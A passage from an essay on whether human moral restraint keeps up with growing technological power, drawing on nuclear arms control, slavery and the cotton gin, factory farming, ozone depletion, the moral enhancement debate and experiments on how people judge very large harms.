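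The treaty did not stop the superpowers from building more nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and the total at the start of 2026 at about 12,187, a fall of 83 per cent. Anyone who had extrapolated the growth of arsenals in 1986 would have been far too pessimistic.

Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the change to 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles followed in 1987, and one to cut long-range forces in 1991. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction took place in the 1990s, although officials often credit later agreements. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so much of the reduction probably reflects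 the end of its rivalry with the United States, in which case a new rivalry could undo it.

Something like that may already be happening. Of the 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and governments have retired the rest. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 in a year while the number available for use rose by 141, so a reader who saw only the total would wrongly think the usable arsenal was shrinking. These figures imply that the stock of retired warheads shrank by about 285. At that pace none would be left in under nine years, and any further growth in the usable stockpile would then raise the total. In *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also attributes the decline entirely to the dismantling of retired American and Russian warheads, and expects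 new warheads to outpace dismantling soon.

The institutions have a mixed record too. More states (191) have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty than any other arms limitation agreement, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons 81 years after the first test, although dozens could probably master the technology. But the latest of the treaty's regular review conferences ended without agreement in May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, UN News (2026) reports. It was the third failure in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called it "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

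New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired earlier in 2026 with no successor. On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed on what *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) describes as a peace declaration. It repeated the Reagan and Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Mint notes that the leaders made no commitment to cut weapons and set no timetable. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Kimball, 2026) calls the outcome "useful but woefully insufficient", since the same three countries reaffirmed the same principle in 2022 and have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball's organisation, the Arms Control Association, campaigns for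 disarmament, but the dates he cites are hard to dispute. Deep cuts followed the original 1985 statement, but so far none have followed its repetition in 2022 or in Shenzhen.

### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of touch with Moscow for days, the air was foul, and the boat carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, was also aboard and helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Much of this account rests on Orlov's memory, and other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain seriously meant to fire.

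On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had registered as rocket exhaust. It is uncertain how close the world came to war, because if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would probably still have looked for confirmation from ground radar before recommending a launch.

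These incidents bear on the gap argument because in both of them the restraint came partly from one man's judgement. In a false alarm in November 1979, by contrast, it came from routine checks. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live computers of the American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Another crew following the same routine would probably have reached the same conclusion.

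### Restraint or luck

People disagree about why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has argued that historians underrate luck because they look for policies that explain every good outcome.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald instead credits a taboo for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Her best evidence comes from wars in which nuclear powers fought opponents who had no nuclear weapons. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using them. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint less well than it explains the peace between the superpowers, though North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers.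 Commanders may also have doubted that the bombs would help against scattered troops, and experiments with hypothetical wars suggest that the American public is less averse to using nuclear weapons than the record of non-use implies.

The fact that no near miss has led to nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose there were ten incidents as serious as the one in 1983. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten would be 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. Escaping all ten is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk. Counting more near misses doesn't settle the matter either, because a long list can mean that the world is accident-prone or that its safeguards keep working. Researchers have to examine how many more things would have had to go wrong in each incident for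 war to follow.

Restraint and luck have probably both helped prevent nuclear war since 1945. Leaders wanted to avoid it, which kept the number of dangerous moments down, but the outcome of some of those moments depended on who happened to be present. Fear of retaliation can restrain governments but not a small group that doesn't feel it, so even proof that deterrence has worked since 1945 would offer little reassurance about Schneier's hobbyist.

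Someone in 1945 who extrapolated from earlier new weapons would have expected armies to use atomic bombs in the next major war. That forecast has been wrong so far. Extrapolation also failed to predict the power of explosives and the growth of arsenals in the nuclear age. The surprise about explosive power was bad, and the other two were good.

### Slavery and the cotton gin

In August 1787 Oliver Ellsworth, a delegate to the convention that wrote the American constitution, predicted that slavery "in time will not be a speck in our country". He expected free labourers to become so plentiful that nobody would need slaves. The prediction was plausible at the time, because Pennsylvania had passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, other northern states were doing the same, and tobacco was exhausting Virginia's soil.

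Six years later Eli Whitney built his cotton gin. The variety of cotton that grew well across most of the South had sticky seeds, and a worker could clean only about a pound of it a day by hand. In Whitney's machine, wire teeth pulled the fibre through slots too narrow for the seeds, and one person could clean about fifty pounds a day. Planting and picking then replaced cleaning as the limit on how much cotton a planter could sell, and planters forced enslaved people to do both. American growers produced about 3,000 bales in 1790 and roughly 4 million in 1860.

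The US census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860, a growth rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or a doubling every 28 years. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, so most of this growth came from births. Owners and traders moved about a million people south and west to the new cotton land, often separating families.

The gin was one of several causes. British mill owners wanted the cotton, and the American government opened the land by buying Louisiana and expelling Native Americans. Some historians also think Whitney gets too much credit, because planters already had simpler gins for other varieties of cotton. But it is hard to see how cotton could have spread so far inland without some such machine.

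Moral opposition to slavery was spreading at the same time. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free the slaves in most of its colonies. The American Anti-Slavery Society was founded in 1833 and claimed about 250,000 members within five years. Yet the number of enslaved Americans roughly doubled between 1833 and 1860. A historian who tracked only opinion in Boston or London would have seen progress and missed that the harm was growing as fast as ever in Mississippi.

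As with war deaths, the trend looks different as a share of population. The enslaved share fell from about 18 per cent to about 13 per cent because the whole country grew so quickly. Ellsworth was right about the direction on that measure, although one person in eight is hardly a speck. But the share is a poor measure here, because the arrival of millions of free immigrants lowered it without helping enslaved people.

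Americans abolished slavery in 1865, 72 years after the invention of the cotton gin and after a civil war that killed around 700,000 soldiers. People extrapolating from trends in 1787 would have expected a peaceful decline that didn't come, while those doing so in 1860 would have expected slavery to keep growing, five years before it was abolished.

### Whether abolition had to happen

For forecasts based on moral progress, why slavery was abolished matters at least as much as when. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery largely because its Caribbean colonies were losing their economic value. On his account, moral opposition to slavery prevailed easily because the industry was already declining.

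Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, side with Williams's critics. They cite the historian Seymour Drescher, who found in 1977 that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament outlawed it, and they conclude that a social movement with moral aims was mainly responsible for the ban. This is encouraging evidence of what people can achieve, but a less comforting basis for forecasts, because movements can fail.

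MacAskill (2025) develops this worry in *Better Futures*. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, so a long list of abolitions doesn't show that each country reached the same moral conclusion independently. Brazil, for example, ended its slave trade in 1850 after British warships entered its harbours to seize slave ships. If most abolitions trace back to one campaign in one powerful country, they are closer to one independent observation than to dozens.

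Opposition to slavery had more than one source. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose up in 1791 and freed themselves. Northern American states began to abolish slavery before Britain had a national campaign. These events weren't fully independent, since books and preachers crossed the Atlantic, but they make it less likely that abolition depended on a few people in London.

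Forced labour in the twentieth century counts against another view, that industrial economies would have dropped slavery anyway because factories need mobile and willing workers. Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in its factories and farms, and the Soviet Union ran a vast system of labour camps while it industrialised. Abolition was also reversible in its early years. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. The evidence favours a middle view, that abolition was likely somewhere but its spread to nearly everywhere by 1900 depended on British power and the results of several wars.

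### Animal farming

In 1900, an observer could have pointed to decades of progress in protecting animals. Britain had passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and banned bull-baiting in 1835. The animal protection movement also had close ties to abolitionism. Anthis and Paez mention that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals.

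Farmers learned to keep animals indoors in very large numbers. From the 1920s they could add vitamin D to chickens' feed, so the birds no longer needed sunlight, and from the late 1940s they used antibiotics to control disease and speed up growth. Breeders also changed the animals. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 breed of chicken and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one about 4.2.

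The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counted about 6.6 billion chickens slaughtered in 1961 and roughly 75 billion in 2022. Here the number per person rose too, from about two a year to more than nine. MacAskill puts the current rate at some 200 million chickens a day. Anthis and Paez use an estimate that the share of animals in intensive systems went from zero in 1900 to around 99 per cent in the United States. The Sentience Institute put the worldwide share for land animals at about three-quarters in 2019.

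People's stated views about animals have moved the other way. When the zoologist Donald Griffin wrote about animal awareness around 1980, most of his colleagues dismissed the subject, but in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans aren't alone in having the brain structures that produce consciousness. In a survey that Anthis and Paez cite, 87 per cent of American adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans can. Yet the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 per cent since 1999. Anthis and Paez distinguish the self-reported moral circle, the beings people say they care about, from the choice-based one, the beings their choices imply they care about. They think the first is expanding in some societies but the second has clearly narrowed.

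Institutions have responded a little. Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* brought intensive farming to the British public's attention in 1964. The European Union agreed in 1999 to ban the barest cages for laying hens and enforced the ban from 2012, 48 years after the book appeared. Such laws cover a minority of the world's farm animals and leave most features of intensive farming in place.

### How animals can change the sign of a trend

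MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* that the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. This comparison covers only the balance of good and bad at a given time and leaves aside how promising the future looks.

Farmed animals are numerous enough that their suffering could outweigh human gains since 1900. Anthis and Paez put the number of animals on factory farms at over 100 billion, including fish. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people is one unit better off than people were in 1900, and each farmed animal has a life that is bad on balance. Total welfare has then fallen if the average animal's suffering, after any discount for its being an animal, exceeds 8 per cent of one person's gain. Without fish, about 30 billion animals remain, and the threshold rises to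 about 27 per cent.

The obvious reply is that animals matter much less than people. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that all sentient beings count but some count more. If animals count for little enough, the overall change is positive again. For example, if a chicken's or a fish's suffering counts for a thousandth of a comparable human loss, even 100 billion animals barely affect the total. Nobody knows how to measure how much less animals count, so people who agree on every fact about farming can disagree about whether the world has improved.

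Critics can also object to the choice of which animals to count. Wild birds and mammals may number around a trillion, and Anthis and Paez cite some writers who believe that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness. If so, farmers who cleared forests may have prevented a great deal of suffering, and including wild animals could change the sign of the total again. Someone who counts only farmed animals has to explain why they leave out the others. Some farmed animals, such as cattle that spend most of their lives on pasture, may also have lives worth living.

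A different criticism is that a slaughter count measures technology and appetite, while moral development is about whom people care for. A lack of vitamins, antibiotics and money for that much meat, rather than kindness, kept people in 1900 from factory farming. This is a sound objection to inferring from the numbers that people have become crueller. But anyone who makes it accepts most of what the gap argument needs, namely that harm grew because people gained a new capacity while their restraint stayed about the same. Of the four cases, animal farming is the clearest example of a moral trend that looked good and failed to predict what people would do with new tools.

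Whether the moral circle has grown or shrunk can even depend on how it is defined. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops caring about one group of 1,000 individuals and starts caring about two groups of 100 each. Its circle now includes one more group but 800 fewer individuals. They don't expect people to stop caring about groups already in the circle, such as women or ethnic minorities. They worry more that the circle will stop growing before it includes every being that can suffer.

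### The ozone layer

Restraint came much faster with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the refrigerants Sagan used as an example of late foresight. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light.

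The United States banned most CFC spray cans from 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling sharply each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic loss. The protocol took effect in 1989 and at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened this to a full phase-out by 1996. Poorer countries had later deadlines and a fund to help them.

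The treaty came 13 years after the warning. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controls, and the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere has been falling since about 2000. Susan Solomon and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2016 that the September ozone hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, though its size varies a good deal from year to year. According to a 2022 UN scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The repair will take several times longer than the negotiations did because CFCs last for decades in the air. The 13-year delay was tolerable because ozone loss builds up slowly, but it would be far too long for a pathogen that spreads in weeks.

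Extrapolation would have misled people in both directions here too. Measurements over Antarctica showed fairly steady ozone from the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, so someone who looked only at ozone would have expected no trouble. But CFC production had grown by around 10 per cent a year before 1974, and extrapolating from that would have led people to expect a disaster. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA later simulated continued growth in production of just 3 per cent a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

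Several conditions made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree on. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. People in rich countries feared skin cancer for themselves and their children. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Almost nobody had to become more altruistic, so the case is good evidence that institutions can bring a technology's harms under control without much moral development.

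It is weaker evidence that they usually will. Diplomats followed a similar plan for climate change, with a framework treaty in 1992 and a protocol in 1997, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent above their 1990 level. Fossil fuels have far more producers than CFCs did, and replacing them costs much more.

Compliance with the protocol has also needed monitoring. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Both findings depended on monitoring stations, which needed funding long after public attention to the treaty had faded.

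### How much four cases can support

The length of each delay depends on when the clock starts and what counts as a response.

| Case | A shorter count | A longer count |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 18 years, from Hiroshima to the 1963 test ban | 42 years, from Hiroshima to the first treaty that eliminated a class of missiles |
| American slavery | 15 years, from the cotton gin to the ban on imports | 72 years, from the cotton gin to abolition |
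| Animal farming | 48 years, from Harrison's book to Europe's cage ban | About 90 years, from the first large indoor flocks to the cage ban |
| Ozone layer | 13 years, from the warning to the Montreal Protocol | 59 years, from the invention of CFCs to the Montreal Protocol |

An optimist can pick the shorter counts and a pessimist the longer ones without either misstating a date. Hindsight also affects which starting point seems natural. The cotton gin does only because historians know what followed its invention in 1793.

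Writers also tend to choose cases for their outcomes. They cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked and factory farming because it continues. They rarely cite technologies that people restrained before any harm occurred. An observation selection effect also excludes any technology that would have caused human extinction, because no one would be left to write about it. A fair sample would start from a list of dangerous capacities compiled by someone who didn't know how each turned out, and no such list exists for the last two centuries.

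Four cases would be too few to support a firm conclusion even if they were a fair sample. Suppose nuclear weapons, slavery and ozone count as cases in which restraint eventually arrived, and animal farming does not. Someone who treated the four as random draws, and started with no opinion about the true success rate, could conclude only that it probably lies between a third and nine-tenths. The cases also aren't independent, since Britain and the United States played leading parts in most of them.

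The four cases also differ in what failure would have meant. Slavery and factory farming have harmed enormous numbers of beings without threatening humanity's survival, and people could argue about them for decades while the harm continued. Unchecked ozone loss would have been terrible, but slow. Only nuclear weapons could plausibly have caused a sudden existential catastrophe. That is the risk that most worried Sagan and Ord, so these histories provide only one relevant case, and the danger in that case is ongoing.

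## Whether moral judgement adapts to new powers: arguments, experiments and surveys

Four historical cases can't settle whether people's morals keep up with their technology. Some philosophers have looked for a general cause, and the best-known candidate is human nature. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how people judge very large harms, and pollsters have asked about morals for most of a century.

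### Why harming may be easier than helping

For almost all of human history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) suggest that human moral psychology evolved to suit those conditions and has changed little since. People care most about themselves, those close to them and the near future. In *Summary of Unfit for the Future*, an outline of their 2012 book, they add that people can't respond adequately to the suffering of large groups.

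They next argue that harming is easier than benefiting. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill a dozen people today, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save a dozen, because that takes both a threat to many lives and the means to stop it. Harming is easier because a living body depends on many conditions at once, and removing one of them is enough to kill, while keeping a person alive means maintaining them all.

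Technology increases both the power to kill and the power to save lives, and the result is lopsided even if it multiplies them equally. Suppose someone can kill 20 people and save 2. If technology multiplies both numbers by 400 million, that person can kill all 8 billion people alive or save 800 million, and nobody can recover from the killing. Persson and Savulescu call an act "Ultimate Harm" if it makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. No act could do as much good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will go on forever.

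A few governments gained the power to do such harm in the mid-twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain it this century, for example through biological weapons. As with Schneier's hobbyists, disaster then requires only a tiny fraction of them to be malicious.

The point about opportunities is convincing, but they also use a weaker argument. They say that a killer takes away all the good in the victim's future, while a rescuer deserves credit for only part of it, because the person rescued will need many other things to go on living. Yet they define a benefit as making someone better off than that person would have been without the act. By that definition, the benefit of saving a drowning child is the whole of the child's remaining life, which is also what drowning the child would take away.

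Smallpox is a harder case for Persson and Savulescu. It killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and a vaccination campaign eradicated it between 1967 and 1977. They answer that someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people much faster. They are probably right about the speed, but the benefit of eradication keeps growing. The World Health Organization estimated that smallpox killed 2 million people in 1967, and at that rate the campaign has prevented nearly 100 million deaths since it ended. A successful attack with the virus could still undo much of this benefit.

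Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, use the same asymmetry against MacAskill's argument that a very good future is much more likely than a very bad one. MacAskill reasons that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this claim about motives, but reply that people also cause harm as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake, and that there are far more ways to damage a complicated system than to improve it.

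Life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, although their reasoning seems to predict that technology should have made life worse. This is probably because people choose which accidental discoveries to keep. Chemists who stumble on a poison throw it away, but they make more of a drug like penicillin. So even if most accidents are harmful, the ones people keep can do a great deal of good. This selection works only as long as somebody survives the bad accidents, so it offers little reassurance about existential catastrophe.

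Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral education probably won't be enough, and that scientists should look for drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They write in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* that they don't expect a single "magic bullet", and they want cultural and social measures too.

### What the critics dispute

The bioethicist John Harris objects both to moral enhancement and to the reasons given for it. He argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". Persson and Savulescu reply that if people can be free even when causes fully determine their actions, enhancement would only make them do what they think is right more often. If freedom instead requires that causes don't fully determine actions, they say, enhancement could never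 be completely effective. Even if moral enhancement is wrong or useless, the gap between technological power and moral judgement could still be real.

Harris also denies that harming people is easier than helping them. Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school can save hundreds of people in minutes, and in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. But Schuringa could save them only because someone else was trying to kill them, and few passengers are ever in that position. His case supports Persson and Savulescu's claim that chances to save many lives are rare and depend on what other people do.

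Harris's better objection concerns racism. He accepts that people may automatically notice race, but says that education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past hundred years without altering anyone's biology. This is good evidence that ordinary methods can change how most people behave. It is less reassuring about catastrophic weapons, because a campaign that persuades 99 people in 100 would greatly reduce racism but might still leave someone willing to release a home-made plague.

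In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Adam Carter and Emma Gordon question whether knowledge and morality can advance separately. They argue that improving someone's mind includes adding wisdom as well as facts, and they count wisdom as both a moral and an intellectual good. If they are right, part of what people call scientific progress is already moral progress. However, this depends on a broad definition of improvement, since a drug that doubled a chemist's memory would raise technological capacity whether or not it made him wise.

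In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution left human morality flexible. People who grow up among signs of disease, violence and competition tend to distrust outsiders. In safer places with working institutions, they can learn to care about foreigners and even animals. Culture can therefore widen moral concern without any change in human nature.

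Replying in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* (2019), Persson and Savulescu accept this explanation as far as it goes. But they object that Buchanan and Powell, who hope for full inclusiveness, also treat human altruism as essentially parochial, which would rule it out. They deny having claimed that biology fixes moral attitudes, and say they consider these attitudes more open to cultural influence than Buchanan and Powell seem to.

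The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and a flexible morality has drawbacks as well as benefits. If people become less generous to outsiders when they feel threatened, a new danger could narrow their sympathies just when governments most need to cooperate. A pandemic that began as an attack, for example, would combine disease, violence and a foreign enemy.

Both sides also rely on guesses about human origins. According to *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, it ultimately matters whether people can change an undesirable disposition, rather than where it came from. This seems right. For example, a doctor advising a man to eat less sugar needs to know whether he can cut down, even though he may have inherited the taste from ancestors who rarely found any.

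Climate change fits Persson and Savulescu's argument less well than weapons do, though they treat both as main examples. People burn fuel to keep warm and get to work, and someone who cared equally about every person on Earth would still need to do both. Cheaper solar panels can cut emissions without making anybody more altruistic. Selfishness still matters, since voters resist paying for benefits that go mostly to foreigners and later generations, but much of the problem is coordination and cost.

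### Haldane and Russell

Two British intellectuals had already argued about whether morality adapts to new powers. In *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane addressed the complaint that humanity with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He first read the essay on 4 February 1923 to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion club whose members had recently seen what artillery and poison gas could do.

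Haldane answered that the dangers of new technology would themselves teach people to handle it. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries without success, and in his view chemists and engineers finally made war so terrible that governments set up the League of Nations. Applied science, he wrote, magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them. He thought another world war or two might be needed to convince the majority. But he also saw a fair chance that such a war would make world organisation impossible, and that humanity would then probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another opportunity.

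Haldane also expected morals to change because he thought virtues were matters of degree, so a change in the scale of human power can turn a good act into a bad one. Patience during an epidemic was a virtue when nobody knew how to stop the disease, but became an offence once people understood hygiene. Patriotism did little damage until patriots had modern weapons.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) was less hopeful. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, he compared people to dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce appetite to survive. He argued that people similarly have instincts for power and rivalry that don't suit industrial society. In his view, science changes what people can do without making them kinder, so it mostly helps those in power get what they already want.

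Russell considered a biological remedy almost a century before Persson and Savulescu. He imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would have to be kind already, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting soldiers with ferocity. Any proposal to improve human morals by technical means still raises the same concern, because the people who most need the treatment would control it.

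In *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, the political scientist Charles Rubin (2005) criticises both Haldane and Russell. He argues that Haldane leaves himself no standard for calling the new morals better than the old. If every new power brings its own ethics, people could adjust to a monstrous practice and feel content. Rubin also doubts Russell's pessimism, since life would surely be much worse than it is if hatred and rivalry were as dominant as Russell supposed.

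Haldane gives a reasonable account of how the World Wars could change morals, but it depends on people learning from disaster. Ord stresses that they can't do this after an existential catastrophe.

### How tools change morals

Haldane's general idea has modern defenders. In *Moral Teleology*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that social change tends towards moral improvement, and that some of its main causes are material. He cites economists who call washing machines and other household appliances "engines of liberation" because they freed women from hours of housework and made it easier for them to take paid jobs. He also cites the view that better farming removed one motive for war by reducing the need to conquer land.

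Sauer draws on the historian Ian Morris, who connects people's values with how they get their energy. Foragers mostly value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accept hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels generally favour equality and tolerate very little violence. If Morris is right, rising technological capacity has twice made people less tolerant of violence.

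These are broad correlations, and other causes could explain them. Sauer also admits that material change can make things worse. He describes the first 10,000 years after the invention of farming as a nightmare that people inflicted on themselves, with forced labour, taxes and less leisure than foragers had enjoyed. His motto is that things refuse to be mismanaged for long, but by his own account this mismanagement lasted 10,000 years. Even if morals always catch up with technology, they may not do so in time to prevent a disaster.

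Other philosophers study *technomoral change*, meaning change in moral beliefs and practices caused by technology. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), by John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, lists six ways this happens. Technology can give people new options or make a decision easier or harder. It can create new relationships, alter what people expect of one another, or shift power between them. It can also change how people perceive a situation, as when a scan lets parents see their unborn child.

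The mechanical ventilator is a clear example of a technology that changed moral judgement. Before doctors had it, a patient who stopped breathing soon lost heartbeat and brain function too. By the 1950s a machine could keep someone's heart beating after the brain had been destroyed, and doctors had to decide whether that person was alive, which nobody had needed to decide before. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death, and most countries later adopted some version of this rule. The change took a decade or two.

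Moral judgement can also adapt to new powers by permitting more. In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians, saying that such bombing had shocked the conscience of humanity. Less than six years later, while he was still president, American crews burned much of Tokyo in a night. Once the bombers existed and the war was under way, people found reasons to use them. Evidence that technology changes morality therefore does not by itself show that it produces restraint.

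All this makes it hard to treat technology and morality as developing independently, one quickly and the other slowly. If new powers lead to new restraints after a delay, the size of the gap depends on how long the delay is compared with the pace of technology. Suppose capacity doubles every ten years and restraint always suits the capacity of twenty years earlier. Capacity is then always four times what restraint is suited to, however long growth continues.

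If capacity starts to double every five years and the delay remains twenty years, the ratio rises to sixteen. If people learn to respond within five years, it falls to two. These numbers are only illustrative, but to judge whether the danger is increasing, it seems more useful to ask whether people respond faster than they used to, and whether they respond with restraint, than to ask whether morals develop more slowly than machines.

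### Two thousand birds and two hundred thousand

Psychologists can test Persson and Savulescu's claim that people respond poorly to large-scale suffering. Anders meant the same thing by the Promethean gap, in which people can do more than they can imagine.

In the best-known test, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked about 1,200 shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, a second read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds hardly changed the amount people offered.

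This striking result is easy to overstate. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of all the birds, ranging from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so respondents may reasonably have thought that every version described a small problem. Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on dead wildlife. The economist Richard Carson, who had worked for the other side, later listed more than thirty comparisons in which people offered more for larger benefits, though their offers usually rose by a much smaller proportion than the benefits did.

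People can show a similar pattern with human lives. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the target disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. Respondents seem to have judged the institute by the share of deaths it would prevent, although each of the extra 91,000 people would presumably want to live as much as the others.

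Other research compares how people respond to one victim and to many. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid students $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics appeared to reduce their sympathy for Rokia.

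This finding has not held up well enough to support much. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment online with 1,004 people and found no difference in donations between those shown the identified child and those shown the statistics. The donations were imaginary, so the experiment could have missed an effect that appears only when people give real money. But an earlier meta-analysis of 41 results had already found an average correlation of only about 0.05, and Maier and colleagues found signs that journals had published the successful studies and missed the others.

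Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked peace best and extinction worst. But fewer than a quarter judged the step from 80 per cent to everyone worse than the step from peace to 80 per cent, even though extinction also rules out every future generation. About half did so after a prompt to think about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did so when told that survivors would go on to build a very good world.

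So people don't naturally give much weight to what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, but reading a sentence or two can change many of their answers. This is more encouraging than if the neglect were fixed. It also suggests that people's first answers depend as much on what came to mind as on what they care about.

People's weak feelings about large numbers of deaths would matter less if institutions calculated the harm. The United States Department of Transportation values each death that a safety measure prevents at roughly $13 million, whether it is the first or the ten-thousandth, so the total does not depend on how strongly officials feel. But governments use such methods mainly for roads and medicines, where accidents are frequent enough to count, and a minister deciding whether to start a war has no such calculation to consult.

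### Asking the public about a nuclear strike

In July 2015, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether ordinary people would accept the use of nuclear weapons. They had the polling firm YouGov present an imaginary war to 780 Americans, and published the results in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In the scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war reaches a stalemate. The president can keep marching on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender.

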